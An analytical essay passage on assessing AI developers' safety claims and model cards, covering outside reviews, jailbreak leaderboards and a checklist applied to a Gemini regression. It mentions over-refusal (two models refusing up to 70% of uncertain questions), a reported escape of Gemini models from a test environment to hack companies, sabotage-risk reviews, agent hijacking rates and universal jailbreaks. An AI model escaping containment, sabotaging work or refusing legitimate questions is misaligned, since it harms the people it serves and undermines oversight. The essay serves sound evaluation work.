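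Suppose one judge misses 20% of bad transcripts. If a second judge also misses 20%, independently of the first, only 4% will get past both. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, 20% will still get past both, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might reflect the biases of the judge, Opus 4.7, and tested whether it favoured work labelled as Claude's. That test can detect favouritism towards the label, but not errors the judge shares with the tested model. The British institute AISI and Andon Labs, an outside testing company, also examined Opus 4.8. Their work reduces the problem, though they repeated the audits on a smaller set of scenarios.

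*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the stronger ones, an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to a threshold, a safeguard and a release decision. One example is the Claude 4 card, in which Anthropic explained why it had added safeguards as a precaution. Samadi found that the Gemini 3 Pro model card could not support Google's decision without a separate safety report. Samadi doesn't ask for longer documents, since length can also make the reasoning hard to find.

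### The case for trusting developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. They can read every flagged output, test versions without safeguards and study real conversations. OpenAI's traffic forecasts depend on data that no outsider has. When an outside tester gets a different result, the tester's limited access may be the reason.

Developers also publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.8 card that attackers given 200 attempts hijacked the model while it was operating a computer in 57% of cases, even with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. Google expanded its reporting for Argon, citing the rapid advance in capabilities. A developer that wanted only to reassure readers would have left much of this out.

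If readers punish developers for disclosing problems, developers may disclose fewer of them. Suppose 20% of models have a serious problem and developers disclose it 80% of the time. When a model card mentions no problem, the chance of a hidden one is about 5%. If bad publicity reduces the disclosure rate to 30%, that chance rises to about 15%, and readers have less reason to trust any card that mentions no problem, including those from honest developers.

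This is a good argument against treating the developer that reports the most regressions as the least safe, though it doesn't justify accepting a developer's explanation for a regression. Google deserves credit for showing the 5.4-point increase in its table, but readers can still ask for evidence to support the explanation below it.

### When outsiders checked

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done some of the most thorough outside reviews. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, and METR agreed with the conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and one received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public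 version to match the later one.

In May 2026, METR agreed with another Anthropic claim, that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report (METR, 2026). It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. METR also recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answer options, since Anthropic had asked only 16 employees for the Opus 4.6 card. A developer's conclusion can therefore be correct even when its report doesn't contain enough evidence to support it.

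Outside companies also supported OpenAI's judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol was below its highest risk level for cyberattacks and biology. OpenAI's system card reports that the security company Irregular found the model as strong as GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger at offensive hacking. The model succeeded 28% of the time on one set of long scenarios, about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5, but still struggled against well-defended targets. SecureBio, which tests biological risks, concluded that the model could help experts substantially but did not replace several skills they would need.

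Google's claim that Argon makes up facts much less often than earlier models also has some outside support. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* cites a hallucination rate of 15% from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the lowest among leading models. Checking Google's claimed fall of more than two thirds would require the older Gemini model's score on the same test.

Other tests have been less favorable. In July 2026 FAR.AI, Adam Gleave's testing organization, used publicly documented techniques to seek help with weapons and cyberattacks from four models. It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how many "universal jailbreaks" FAR.AI found, meaning attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

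| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Google's red team had found Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety "similar" to that of Gemini 3 Pro. FAR.AI's result doesn't contradict this, because both models may have been easy to jailbreak. But it does show that a comparison with a predecessor offers readers little reassurance. Google's red teamers also used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison model when they found "no egregious concerns" with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

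The zeros for the other two models are encouraging but not conclusive. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3% for attacks of that kind. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, and Amazon had already got around Fable 5's safeguards in a different way.

An outside test can also show the limits of a developer's own test without proving it wrong, as AISI's simulation did for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget mentions a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Google had found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could not get around the restrictions in Google's own tests. The two accounts conflict only if Gemini 3.7 Flash was among the models that escaped, and Engadget doesn't name those models.

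Rival developers have a stronger motive than most evaluators to find faults in a model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safety filters relaxed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than OpenAI's o3 to assist with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for biological weapons. Anthropic's models were more cautious, but two refused up to 70% of questions when uncertain. Mowshowitz would like developers to run their detailed tests on each other's models, because readers often see a score and can't tell whether it is good.

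Even a very large outside test may not help readers assess a particular model. AISI has tested 22 models under anonymous labels and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Every model was vulnerable, but nobody can compare the anonymous results with a developer's card. OpenAI and Anthropic have also objected that government institutes in different countries use different methods.

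Outside reviewers usually need the developer's permission to see confidential evidence, and developers don't always seek a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. Reviewers who do get access can tell readers how much remains hidden. METR stated that the redactions to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

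### Questions for a reader

A reader can work through these questions in order and stop early if, for example, chance explains the result. The answers are for Gemini 3.8 Flash's multilingual regression.

1. What got worse, and compared with what? In an automated test, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke the content policy 5.4 points more often than Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google gives neither model's violation rate.
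2. Could chance explain the difference? Probably not, if Google used 1,000 prompts or more. It doesn't give the number.
3. What is the developer's explanation for this result? Google offers only its standard sentence, which doesn't separate false positives from mild violations.
4. Which outputs did people read? Google mentions only flagged content and gives no counts for either model. A review of the new model's flags alone can't explain an increase.
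5. Would the developer have written the same thing about a serious regression? Google has used this sentence in every card since November 2025, so it is hardly evidence either way.
6. Would a serious regression have stopped the launch? Google names launch thresholds only for child safety, so readers don't know whether a multilingual result could have blocked the release.
7. Has anyone else measured the same thing? Google's red team found similar or improved safety, but Google doesn't say which languages it covered. None of the outside tests described above measured Gemini 3.8 Flash's content safety by language.
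8. What depends on the answer? For a company whose product works only in English, very little. A company that serves customers in Hindi or Korean should treat the 5.4 points as real until it has tested both models in that language.

The company in the last answer could write prompts typical of its customers, send them to both models, and have speakers of the language label the responses without knowing which model wrote them. It would need about 380 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10.4%, and about 1,300 from each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45.4%.
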